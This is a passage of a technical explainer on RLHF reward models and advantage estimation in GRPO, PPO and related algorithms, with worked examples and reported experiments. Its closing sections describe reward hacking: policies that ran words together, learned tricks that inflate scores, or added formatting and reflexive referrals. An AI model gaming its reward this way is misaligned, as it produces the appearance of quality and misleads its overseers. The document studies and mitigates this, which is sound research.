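| Perfect ranking, shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The judge itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the perfect ranking and shrunken gaps raised the judge's score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect models did better than training on the judge's own scores. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner, and the judge's score sometimes fell. The accurate models also improved the policy while moving it less far from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence.

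The sixth model shows that a gap's influence on the update depends on the gaps for other prompts. Its gaps were 1,000 times too small on half of the prompts, so the other half determined almost the entire update. Accuracy can't detect this kind of error because it doesn't compare gaps across prompts.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the judge's score. Accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28 with the increase in the judge's score. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, and the negative correlation for accuracy is due in large part to one model that was built to be accurate and slow.

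Later versions of the experiment used a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, and gave weaker results.

| Experiment | Variance and reward used for training | Variance and judge's score | Variance plus accuracy and judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial training data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different judge | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
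| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The first column of correlations is weaker evidence than it appears because it measures progress in each reward model's own units. A reward model with wider gaps therefore shows a larger gain for the same change in behaviour. The judge's score is a fairer test because it uses one scale for all the policies. On that test, variance alone predicted progress only modestly in the smaller models, while variance and accuracy together usually predicted it much better. In the exception, most of the reward models had similar variances, so the measure could do little to distinguish them.

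The team's normalisation of the rewards also affects the comparison. They divided each model's scores by a single standard deviation, calculated over ten responses to each of 500 prompts. This sets the total variance to 1, and the first table reports the share that lies within prompts. For the judge, that share was only about a quarter. The rest came from differences between the average scores of different prompts, which do not affect the policy gradient. Dividing by the overall standard deviation therefore shrank the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt more for the judge than for the five trained models, which may explain part of the judge's slow start.

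The last row of the correlation table partly addresses this concern. For that row, the team divided each model's scores by the typical spread within prompts, which should give every model the same average reward variance. The original variances still predicted which models' own rewards would increase faster during training. The theorem's minimum time depends on the average variance, so it can't explain differences that remain once the averages are equal, but the way variance is distributed over prompts might explain them.

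A second set of experiments used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several policies of about 1 to 3 billion parameters. The table gives the increase in the judge's score for the three smallest policies after two epochs.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
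| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model performed best for each policy, as the theory allows, although the lead for Pythia-1B was within the variation between runs. When the team repeated the Llama-3.2-1B experiment with GRPO, the results for the four reward models were too close to rank. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest increases in its own score. But it was also the least accurate on the policies' responses, and those increases brought comparatively little improvement according to the judge. High variance makes a policy learn faster even when the reward model doesn't favor better responses, as with a model that gives a reward gap of 100 for spelling.

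### Would multiplying all the rewards help?

Reward variance depends on the scale of the scores, so rescaling them seems like an easy fix for low variance. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the variance 100 times as large without changing any ranking.

Developers estimate gradients from samples, so multiplying the reward gap enlarges the noise in the estimate as much as the signal. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per prompt. A good response with a probability of 1% appears in about 2% of such pairs. In the other 98%, both responses are poor. If their scores are equal, there is no gap to multiply, and if their scores differ slightly because of errors in the reward model, multiplication enlarges those errors.

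Scaling up all the rewards by the same factor also leaves the ratios between prompts' reward gaps unchanged. In the sixth reward model, half of the prompts would still have gaps 1,000 times too small. Adam largely cancels a uniform change in gradient size, so the main lasting effect would be a weaker KL penalty. In preliminary experiments, the team found that scaling the rewards didn't change their results. They leave open whether a subtler form of scaling could help, particularly with more samples per prompt.

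They also suggest, but did not test, training reward models with larger margins. A margin can widen the gap between responses of different quality relative to other variation in the scores, which multiplying the scores can't do. But unless the margins reflect how much people care about each difference, they will widen the gaps for trivial differences as well as serious ones.

Another option is to change the policy instead of the reward model. In their 2023 experiments, Razin and colleagues found that raising the learning rate, making the model's outputs more random, and rewarding varied outputs were all inadequate for inputs with low reward variance. Briefly training the model on example answers first worked better, because it made good responses common enough for the algorithm to sample them. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after training on examples for 1% of the inputs reached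 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them.

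## What does advantage estimation do to reward gaps?

Reinforcement-learning algorithms differ in which baseline they subtract from each reward and whether they then divide by the spread of the rewards. The division is the step that can erase the size of a reward gap.

### Five ways to compute an advantage

PPO takes its baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. In the simplest version, each word's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made just before that word. At the first word, the prediction is the same for every response to the prompt, so the advantages of two responses differ by the full reward gap. Later predictions differ between responses. Once a medical answer has named a lethal dose, for example, an accurate value function already predicts a low reward, so the words after the dose get advantages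 near zero. The negative advantages go to the dose and the words leading up to it.

Training a second network is expensive, and its predictions can be wrong. Four newer algorithms use the rewards of other sampled responses instead. If a prompt has G responses, with mean reward m and standard deviation s, the advantage of response i is:

- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out): rᵢ − the mean of the other G − 1 rewards
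- Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"): rᵢ − m
- GRPO: (rᵢ − m) / s
- REINFORCE++: (rᵢ − batch mean) / batch standard deviation, where a batch contains responses to many prompts

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that RLOO advantages are just Dr. GRPO advantages multiplied by a constant, G/(G − 1), where G is the number of responses per prompt. RLOO's are twice as large with two responses and 14% larger with eight, and changing the learning rate compensates for the difference.

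Suppose a batch has two prompts with two responses each. The responses to the first prompt receive scores of 1.0 and 1.1, and the responses to the second receive 1.0 and 9.0.

| Algorithm | Advantages for 1.0 and 1.1 | Advantages for 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (first word, predictions of 1.05 and 5) | −0.05, +0.05 | −4, +4 |
| RLOO | −0.1, +0.1 | −8, +8 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.05, +0.05 | −4, +4 |
| GRPO | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
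| REINFORCE++ | −0.59, −0.56 | −0.59, +1.73 |

The second gap is 80 times as large as the first, and every algorithm except GRPO keeps that ratio. With two responses, each reward is half the gap away from the mean, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. GRPO divides one by the other, so it always gives +1 and −1, which turns the reward model's scores back into a record of which response won.

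REINFORCE++ keeps the ratio because it divides every reward in the batch by the same number. But it also subtracts the same mean from every reward, so here both responses to the first prompt get negative advantages. This makes almost no difference on average, since a constant baseline cancels out, but it makes individual updates noisier. The noise can be large with a reward model trained on comparisons, because the overall level of its scores on each prompt is arbitrary. One variant avoids the problem by subtracting each prompt's mean before dividing by the batch's standard deviation, which gives advantages of ±0.018 and ±1.41 in this example.

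### What survives in larger groups

With three or more responses to a prompt, GRPO preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give advantages of −0.82, −0.59 and +1.41, while rewards of 0, 9 and 10 give −1.41, +0.59 and +0.82. The update therefore makes the middle response less likely in the first case and more likely in the second.

However, the advantages don't preserve the absolute size of the gaps. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.1 give the same advantages as 0, 1 and 10. The squared advantages in a group always average 1, unless all the rewards are equal. In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. A correct medical answer gets 2.65 if the other seven are equally dangerous, and a correctly spelled answer also gets 2.65 if the other seven have the same typo.

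This changes how much each prompt influences shared parameters relative to the others. In the earlier example with a single parameter for detail, it took 500 style prompts to balance one medical prompt. With GRPO and large groups, each prompt pushes the parameter by 0.5, so two style prompts outweigh the medical one.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes where training stops, because GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss separately and doesn't divide it. Suppose a policy has two possible responses that start out equally likely, and β is 0.5. Without the division, the probability of the better response ends at 60% if the reward gap is 0.2 and at practically 100% if the gap is 100. With GRPO and groups of eight, it ends at about 99.5% in both cases. By then, nearly all the groups that still produce an update contain the better response seven times and the worse one once. Their updates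 balance the penalty when the log-odds of the better response have risen by about √7/β, or 5.3, regardless of the reward gap.

### Extra weight for easy and hard prompts

GRPO's best-known use is in mathematics and programming, where a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every nonzero gap is then 1, so dividing by the group's standard deviation has no differences in size to erase, but it still changes how much each prompt counts.

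Let p be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly. The expected reward is p, and the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the expected update follows ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With the division and a large group, it follows

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

The factor 1/√(p(1 − p)) is the weight that GRPO gives to a small improvement in the success rate p. GRPO therefore maximises a function of p whose derivative is this factor. That function is 2 arcsin √p, because its derivative is 2 · [1/√(1 − p)] · [1/(2√p)], which simplifies to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

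| Success rate | Weight | Push without the division | Push with the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.048 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 10.1 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

The pushes are for a policy with one right and one wrong response. With the division, a prompt that the policy rarely solves still gets a smaller push than one it solves half the time, but the difference is much smaller. The weights are symmetrical, so a success rate of 95% has the same weight as one of 5%. Compared with going from 50% to 55%, going from 5% to 10% increases the arcsine objective nearly twice as much, and going from 95% to 100% increases it 4.5 times as much.

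These weights depend on how often the policy succeeds, not on how much anyone cares about the answer. In an earlier example, the policy gave the correct medical answer once in 10,000 attempts, with a gap of 100, and made a style fix half the time, with a gap of 0.2. The pushes were 0.01 and 0.05. With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation leaves the medical push at 0.01, because its standard deviation is 1, and raises the style push to 0.5. Relative to the style prompt, the medical prompt gains from the extra weight on rare successes but loses more from the removal of its large gap.

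Bay and Yearick estimated the effect using Big-Math, 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They counted a problem as extreme if the model solved it less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. In the large-group limit, extreme problems supply 24.7% of the total push with the division and 13.9% without it.

They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts with success rates drawn from the same data. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of prompts that started out hardest was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. Part of GRPO's lead could come from larger steps, since it divides every advantage by a standard deviation of at most 0.5, which at least doubles it. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so putting extra weight on hard prompts could not worsen performance on the others. In a language model, it might.

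### What small groups change

Groups usually contain only 8 or 16 responses, which weakens the difficulty weight. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 66% of groups. The rewards are then equal, so the advantages are zero and the prompt produces no update. According to Bay and Yearick's formula, a group of eight produces on average 54% of the update a large group would at a success rate of 5%, and 93% at 50%. The effective weights are therefore about 2.5 and 1.9 instead of 4.6 and 2.0, so the harder prompt gets only about a third more weight.

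In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a different effect, which arises even without the division. They compare Dr. GRPO's advantage, which uses the sampled group's success rate, with the advantage calculated from the policy's true success rate. They look only at mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers.

A mixed group has at least one right answer, so if the true success rate is 5%, the rate in mixed groups of eight is at least 12.5% and averages 14.9%. This makes the baseline too high, so a right answer gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 0.95, and a wrong one gets −0.145 instead of −0.05. In mixed groups on easy prompts, the baseline is too low, so the penalty for wrong answers is too small.

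Yang and colleagues argue that such errors can cause a policy to learn too little from hard prompts, but they note that the bias disappears when groups with all right or all wrong answers are included. Wrong answers get too large a penalty in mixed groups and none in groups where every answer is wrong. Averaged over all groups of eight, right and wrong answers both get 7/8 of their true advantages, whatever the success rate. This is the same constant factor that separates Dr. GRPO from RLOO, and it doesn't favour easy prompts over hard ones. The researchers report better results on five mathematics benchmarks from a method that reweights prompts by difficulty, but the improvement may come from the new weights themselves rather than from removing a bias.

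Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct the error in mixed groups. At a success rate of 5%, the true normalised advantage of a right answer is 4.36, but no advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65.

### When the division amplifies noise

A program that checks answers gives two correct solutions exactly the same reward, but a reward model almost never gives two equally good replies the same score. It may score them 2.01 and 2.03, and GRPO will turn that accidental difference into advantages of −1 and +1.

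Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe the problem in terms of signal and noise. They treat each reward as a true value f plus an error ε with variance τ². The standard deviation of the rewards for a prompt is then about

s ≈ √(Var(f) + τ²)

Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt. On a medical prompt where the true values have a standard deviation of 2, dividing by s shrinks the error to 0.05. On a prompt where all the responses are equally good, s is 0.1, so the division enlarges the error to 1. The second prompt then contributes as much to the update as the first, even though its reward differences are all error. Without the division, the error is 0.1 on both prompts, and the real differences on the medical prompt are 20 times as large.

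Li and colleagues tested the division while developing Darling, a method that multiplies each response's reward by a measure of how much it differs from the others in its group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, scoring eight responses per prompt with a Bradley-Terry reward model. For comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with rewards of 1 or 0 from a checking program.

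| Training and measure | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| GRPO: Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| GRPO: distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Darling: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 51.6% | 55.2% |
| Darling: Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| Darling: distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 3.35 | 5.49 |
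| GRPO, mathematics: correct on one attempt | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| GRPO, mathematics: at least one correct in 128 attempts | 53.4% | 53.4% |

Removing the division improved quality and diversity with the reward model, except for one small drop well within the margin of error. It made almost no difference in mathematics. Li and colleagues conclude that normalising is harmful when rewards are noisy and close together, but has little effect when they are sparse and noise-free.

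The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the two settings also differed in the model, the prompts and the KL penalty. The effect in mathematics may be small partly because the difficulty weight varies much less in groups of eight than the large-group formula implies. With the reward model, removing the division would help even if the scores contained no noise, provided that larger gaps marked more important differences. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the improvement came from less noise or from more accurate weighting of prompts. GPT-4o judged the responses, so the win rates don't show directly how people would judge them.

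Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found a related problem in agents, models that take a series of actions in an environment such as a puzzle or an online shop. They sorted prompts by reward variance and found that the part of the gradient that came from rewards grew with the variance, while the part that came from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed the same on every prompt. When the variance is low, an update therefore mostly reflects those two terms, which don't depend on how well the agent does its task. They argue that this leads agents to write reasoning that sounds varied but depends little on the particular input.

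One experiment tested whether reward variance matters by training four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Each agent used a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. The success rates were 21.1% and 19.5% for the two quarters with the highest variance, and 10.7% and 11.0% for the other two. Keeping only high-variance prompts at each step also raised GRPO's success rate on Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1%.

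Their mathematical analysis assumes that advantages are not divided by the standard deviation of the rewards, so prompts with low reward variance have small advantages. GRPO's division scales those advantages back up, but much of what it enlarges may be noise. Filtering out the low-variance prompts before the update prevents this. It also preserves some information about the size of the gaps, since prompts with larger gaps are more likely to stay. Among the remaining prompts, however, GRPO still gives a gap of 8 no more influence than a gap of 2.

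High variance isn't always useful either. In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses ice and may slide in the wrong direction, filtering lowered GRPO's success rate by 3 points. With PPO, filtering stopped helping when the ice was almost entirely random, because the rewards then varied mainly with luck.

### Reasons to normalise

The division makes step sizes predictable. Without it, if a reward model's scores range over 30 points on one prompt and half a point on another, a learning rate that suits the first will barely change the policy on the second. Rewards also bunch together as the policy improves, so updates would shrink without rescaling. Yang and colleagues see stabilising the size of updates as the main function of normalisation.

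Group normalisation also makes prompts comparable when the differences in scale between them are meaningless. A developer may train one policy on both mathematics, with rewards of 0 and 1, and conversation, with scores from a reward model, and there is no natural way to convert between the two scales. Even gaps from a single reward model can be misleading when compared across prompts. For example, group normalisation would have restored the influence of the prompts whose gaps Razin and colleagues shrank by a factor of 1,000.

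In the RAGEN-2 experiments without filtering, GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9% on FrozenLake, compared with 23.2% for Dr. GRPO. The two were within a point of each other on the other three tasks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the division, because Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's adjustment for response length, but it is a reason to doubt that removing the division always helps.

Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation therefore depends on what the gaps mean. If a reward model has learned only from wins and losses, it may have little reliable information about which prompts matter more, so dividing loses little. But if a developer has collected graded labels or willingness-to-pay data so that a medical error counts for more than a typo, GRPO discards that difference between prompts. Normalising over the whole batch is a compromise. It keeps the overall step size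 stable and preserves the ratios between gaps, but a few extreme rewards can shrink all the other advantages in the batch.

### Rewards with several components

Developers often add several rewards together, weighting each by how much it matters. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum can cancel those weights.

Suppose the total reward is helpfulness plus 0.1 times brevity. On one prompt, a long response scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, and a short one scores 1 for each. The totals are 3.0 and 1.1, so GRPO gives the long response an advantage of +1 and the short one −1. On another prompt, both responses score 2 for helpfulness, but the first scores 0 for brevity and the second scores 1. The totals are 2.0 and 2.1, so the first response gets −1 and the second gets +1. The 0.1 difference on this prompt pushes the policy as hard as the 1.9 difference on the first. If the developer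 cuts the weight on brevity to 0.001, the advantages on both prompts stay the same.

With a larger group, the intended weight has some effect as long as helpfulness varies. When helpfulness doesn't vary, the other component determines every advantage. This problem arises in *DIET* (2025), a method for training reasoning models to write shorter solutions. If all the solutions to a question are correct, GRPO ranks them by length alone, and the size of the length penalty cancels out. The same happens if all the solutions are wrong, so on the hardest questions the model learns to write shorter wrong answers, even if the developer chose a tiny penalty there to leave room for longer reasoning.

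A developer can preserve the weights by normalising each component separately and then combining the results. In the example, the brief response on the second prompt would then get an advantage of +0.1. The long response on the first prompt would get +1 for helpfulness and −0.1 for brevity, or +0.9 in total. This preserves the relative weight of helpfulness and brevity but not the size of each gap, since a tiny difference in helpfulness would still count as +1.

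### Rewards that depend on the group

Subtracting a group's mean reward is harmless only if one response can't affect the rewards of the others. Darling doesn't meet this condition, because a response that differs from the rest of its group also makes the others more distinctive, which raises their rewards.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens in such cases. For a group of K responses, they show that the expected update follows

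own reward + α × effect on the others' rewards

A developer who wants the group as a whole to score well needs α = 1. Subtracting the group mean gives α = −1/(K − 1) instead, with or without RLOO's constant factor. The negative sign means that a response gets a larger advantage if it lowers the other responses' rewards, as in a tournament.

With two responses, advantage estimation completely removes a bonus for being different. Suppose both have a quality of 0.8, and a bonus triples the reward of responses that differ from each other. Two different responses get 2.4 each, and two identical ones get 0.8 each. The rewards within each pair are equal, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about diversity. With K responses and a simple bonus based on differences between pairs, the fraction of the bonus that remains is (K − 2) / (2(K − 1)), which is always less than one half.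 It is one third with four responses and three sevenths with eight.

Gao and colleagues propose Team-GRPO, which sets α to 1. With more than two responses, it computes the group's mean reward with and without each response, and multiplies the difference by K to get that response's advantage. They tested it by training a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country would. Before training, the error, measured as the squared distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one, was 0.20.

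| Responses per question | Error with GRPO | Error with Team-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With two responses, GRPO gave almost the same answer every time, usually the most popular one. These runs subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Adding the division left the error at 0.51 with two responses and 0.21 with four.

The team also trained models on open-ended prompts with a reward similar to Darling's. With two responses per prompt, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it to 4.56. Team-GRPO's individual answers scored lower than GRPO's, at 8.51 against 9.04, but the reward was designed to trade some quality for variety. With eight responses, GRPO produced 3.51 distinct answers and Team-GRPO 4.55. Darling also used eight responses per prompt, which may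 be why it increased diversity even though it subtracted the group mean.

Multiplying a simple bonus by 3 with four responses, or by 7/3 with eight, can correct for the loss. With two responses, no multiplier is enough because none of the bonus is left. No multiplier fully corrects a reward that multiplies quality by difference, as Darling's does.

The competition is less of a problem when the reward is a win rate within the group, such as the share of the other responses that a judge considers worse. Each win for one response is a loss for another, so the group's average is always 50%. No policy can raise that average, so α = 1 would produce no learning. A developer who uses win rates presumably wants each response to beat the others, and subtracting the group mean rewards that, with a push K/(K − 1) times as strong as the win rates alone would give. But a win rate records only how many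 responses were worse, not by how much, so any difference in strength is lost before the algorithm computes an advantage.

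## What do scaling, clipping and reshaping rewards change?

Most training code changes the reward model's scores before computing advantages. Developers may multiply all the rewards by a constant, shift and rescale them using the batch's mean and standard deviation (called whitening), or apply a curve that shrinks some gaps between rewards more than others. Only some of these operations change which policy is best under the KL-penalised objective.

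| Operation | New reward | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | r − b(x) | None |
| Scale | c · r | Same as dividing β by c |
| Whitening with fixed statistics | (r − m) / s | Same as multiplying β by s |
| Clipping | r, held between two limits | Gaps beyond the limits disappear |
| Curve | f(r) | Ratios between gaps change |

### Scale and the KL coefficient

If every reward is multiplied by a positive constant c, the objective becomes

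E[c · r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL)

The c in front of the bracket multiplies every policy's value equally, so it can't affect which policy is best. The bracket contains the original objective with β divided by c. For example, with β = 0.5, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4 in the best policy. Tripling all the rewards raises that factor to 403, and so does dividing β by 3. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the rewards.

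Whitening subtracts the mean from every reward, which doesn't change the best policy, and divides by the standard deviation s. If s is 4, the KL penalty becomes four times as strong relative to the rewards. Code that recalculates s during training also changes the strength of the penalty. If the rewards become more similar and s falls from 2 to 0.5, the effective β falls to a quarter of its earlier value, even though the β setting stays the same.

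All this assumes that the code adds the KL penalty after whitening. If it whitens the reward and the penalty together, it divides both by s, so their balance stays the same.

### Why training responds differently

The algebra describes the policy that training would eventually settle on. How the size of rewards affects training before that point depends on the optimiser, PPO's limits on each update, and the value function.

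Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, and of its square, v, and moves the parameter by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Multiplying all the gradients by 10 multiplies both m and √v by 10, so Adam's step hardly changes unless the gradients are as small as ε, a constant that prevents division by zero. They can be that small in a language model. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used ε = 0.00001 for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. If a gradient of total length 1 were spread evenly over 6.9 billion parameters, each component would be about 0.000012. Multiplying that gradient by 10 would then lengthen the step by a factor of 1.7. Many PPO implementations also normalise the advantages over each batch, which cancels any overall scaling before Adam receives the gradient.

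Neither mechanism cancels the change in the balance between reward and penalty, which matters more as the policy moves away from the starting model.

PPO also limits how much it can gain from one batch of responses. It reuses each batch for several updates and tracks the ratio ρ between a word's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. For a word with advantage A, PPO maximises

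min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

Here ε is a different constant, usually 0.2. Once a word with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely, the objective stops rising, whether the advantage is 1 or 100. In principle, this prevents a huge reward from causing a huge change in one batch. But Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that every ratio starts at exactly 1, so the limit has no effect on the first step, whose size depends on the gradient and the optimiser. In their experiments with simulated robots, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit, though the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small.

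The value function is more sensitive to scale because it has to predict the rewards in their own units. Developers often start it as a copy of the reward model. If typical scores are 4 and the code multiplies them by 10, the copy predicts about 4 when the reward is 40, and the advantages are wrong until its predictions adjust. Some implementations slow this adjustment by limiting how far each prediction can usefully move per batch. With a limit of 0.2, the setting Huang and colleagues used, moving from 4 to 40 would take about 180 batches. Normalising the advantages removes an error that is the same everywhere, but not one that differs between prompts or between parts of a response.

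### Conflicting results from 2020 to 2024

The case for reward scaling came from experiments on simulated robots. Engstrom and colleagues studied a standard PPO implementation that divided each reward by the standard deviation of a running, discounted sum of rewards. They trained agents to walk with every combination of four implementation details, including reward scaling, switched on or off. They used five random seeds and chose the best learning rate for each combination. The agents needed three of the details, including reward scaling, to reach the highest rewards. In the same year, *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reported that multiplying rewards by a constant worked as well as the more complicated scheme, and that scaling more than doubled the average reward on three walking and hopping tasks.

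Standard training on these tasks has no starting model and no KL penalty, so scaling the rewards can't change which policy is best, and the gains must have come from easier optimisation. The second paper hypothesises that large rewards had outweighed the value function's predictions in the advantages, and that scaling corrected this.

The results did not fully carry over to language models. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested several variants of PPO on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation had little effect on the course of training. Without further constraints, the reward model's scores kept rising while human and GPT-4 evaluations did not improve. Scaling may have helped less than it did with the robots because a chatbot usually gets one score per response instead of a reward at every step, and because the value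 function here started as a copy of the reward model, so it was already on roughly the right scale.

The researchers had more success when they also clipped the whitened reward:

new reward = clip((r − m) / s, −δ, δ)

A small limit δ removes most of the information about how far each reward is from the average. With δ = 0.3, one of the settings tested, about three quarters of normally distributed rewards would be clipped to one limit or the other, showing little more than whether each response was above or below average. Larger limits let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later in training, but people did not rate those policies higher. Even with δ = 0.3, the warning signs kept rising slowly, and the paper predicts that longer training would have led to the same collapse. Its recommended method combines whitening and loose clipping with a KL penalty and several other changes,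 so its good final results don't show what the clipping contributed.

In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared PPO with and without whitening while reproducing OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred summaries from the models trained with whitening less often, but those summaries were shorter and the judge tended to favour longer ones. At equal lengths, both sets of models performed about equally well.

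The shorter summaries may result from how the code computes rewards. Every token (a word or part of a word) gets a small KL penalty, and the last token also gets the reward model's score. The optional whitening step subtracts the mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and adds the mean back. Suppose each summary has 30 tokens and a score of 4.5, and the KL penalties are negligible. The mean reward per token is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.81, so whitening changes a reward of 0 to −0.036. Ten extra tokens would therefore lower the total reward by 0.36, which is an unintended length penalty. If the mean had been negative, the same arithmetic would have produced a length bonus.

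Lambert lists reward normalisation among the details that differ between open-source tools, and describes a version that maps all rewards to between 0 and 1. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a training toolkit, normalises rewards for stability. *VinePPO* (2024) does not normalise its rewards for mathematics because they are already either 0 or 1.

### Why the largest rewards may be the least trustworthy

Training favors high scores whatever their cause, so the reward model errors that affect the policy are not a random sample. Suppose the scores of ordinary responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while one response in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 6 to its score without making it better. The trick appears in only 0.6% of responses that score above 1, but in about 97% of those that score above 4. A policy trained to produce scores above 4 would mostly learn the trick, even though the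 reward model scores nearly all responses correctly at the start of training.

The comparisons used to train the reward model do little to prevent this, because they contain few responses like the ones an over-optimised policy writes and because Bradley-Terry training does not limit the reward gap when all the labels agree.

Huang and colleagues saw an extreme case in two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model, where the policies learned to run words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, yet these runs achieved higher total reward than the others even after the KL penalty. Their KL divergences were about 50 and 85, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracted only 2.5 and 4.25 from their reward, and the extra score from the reward model was larger than that.

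Moderate scores can be much more reliable than high ones. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) converted scores into the reward model's probability that the policy's response would beat one from the starting model. These probabilities tracked the judgements of another language model, DeepSeek-V3, up to about 0.8. Above that, they were much less useful for predicting which response DeepSeek-V3 would choose. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of only 1.4, so in this experiment the scores became unreliable long before they looked extreme.

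### The log-sigmoid transform

If high scores deserve less trust, a developer can make further increases count for less once a response is already good. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a curve with this property:

new reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The derivation starts by calling a response "good" if a person would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref). With the logarithm of this probability as the reward, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

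π₀(y|x) · P(good)^(1/β)

At β = 1, this is the distribution that results from sampling the starting model repeatedly and keeping only the good responses.

The authors illustrate the difference with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. If β is 1 and training uses the original scores, the best policy multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about 10. With the transformed scores, it multiplies them by only 1.01. The authors doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, and a person would hardly care about the difference.

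The reference has to vary with the prompt, because the overall level of a reward model's scores on each prompt is arbitrary. For helpfulness, the reference was the score that 15% of the starting model's responses would exceed, which the team estimated from 64 sampled responses per prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Using 0 as the reference for every prompt made the results worse than leaving the rewards unchanged. Subtracting the references without applying the curve had no effect, as expected from the table at the start of this section.

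Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, using a 220-million-parameter reward model. They repeated the training with many values of β to compare policies equally far from the starting model. The transformed rewards gave higher win rates at every distance, measured with either a larger reward model or another version of PaLM 2. The PaLM 2 evaluation is a useful check because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller one and could share some of its mistakes.

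Responses from the policies trained on transformed rewards also received fewer very high and fewer very low scores, and these policies relied less on shortcuts. The policies trained on the original rewards had learned to format helpful answers as lists and to answer sensitive questions by recommending a therapist or another professional.

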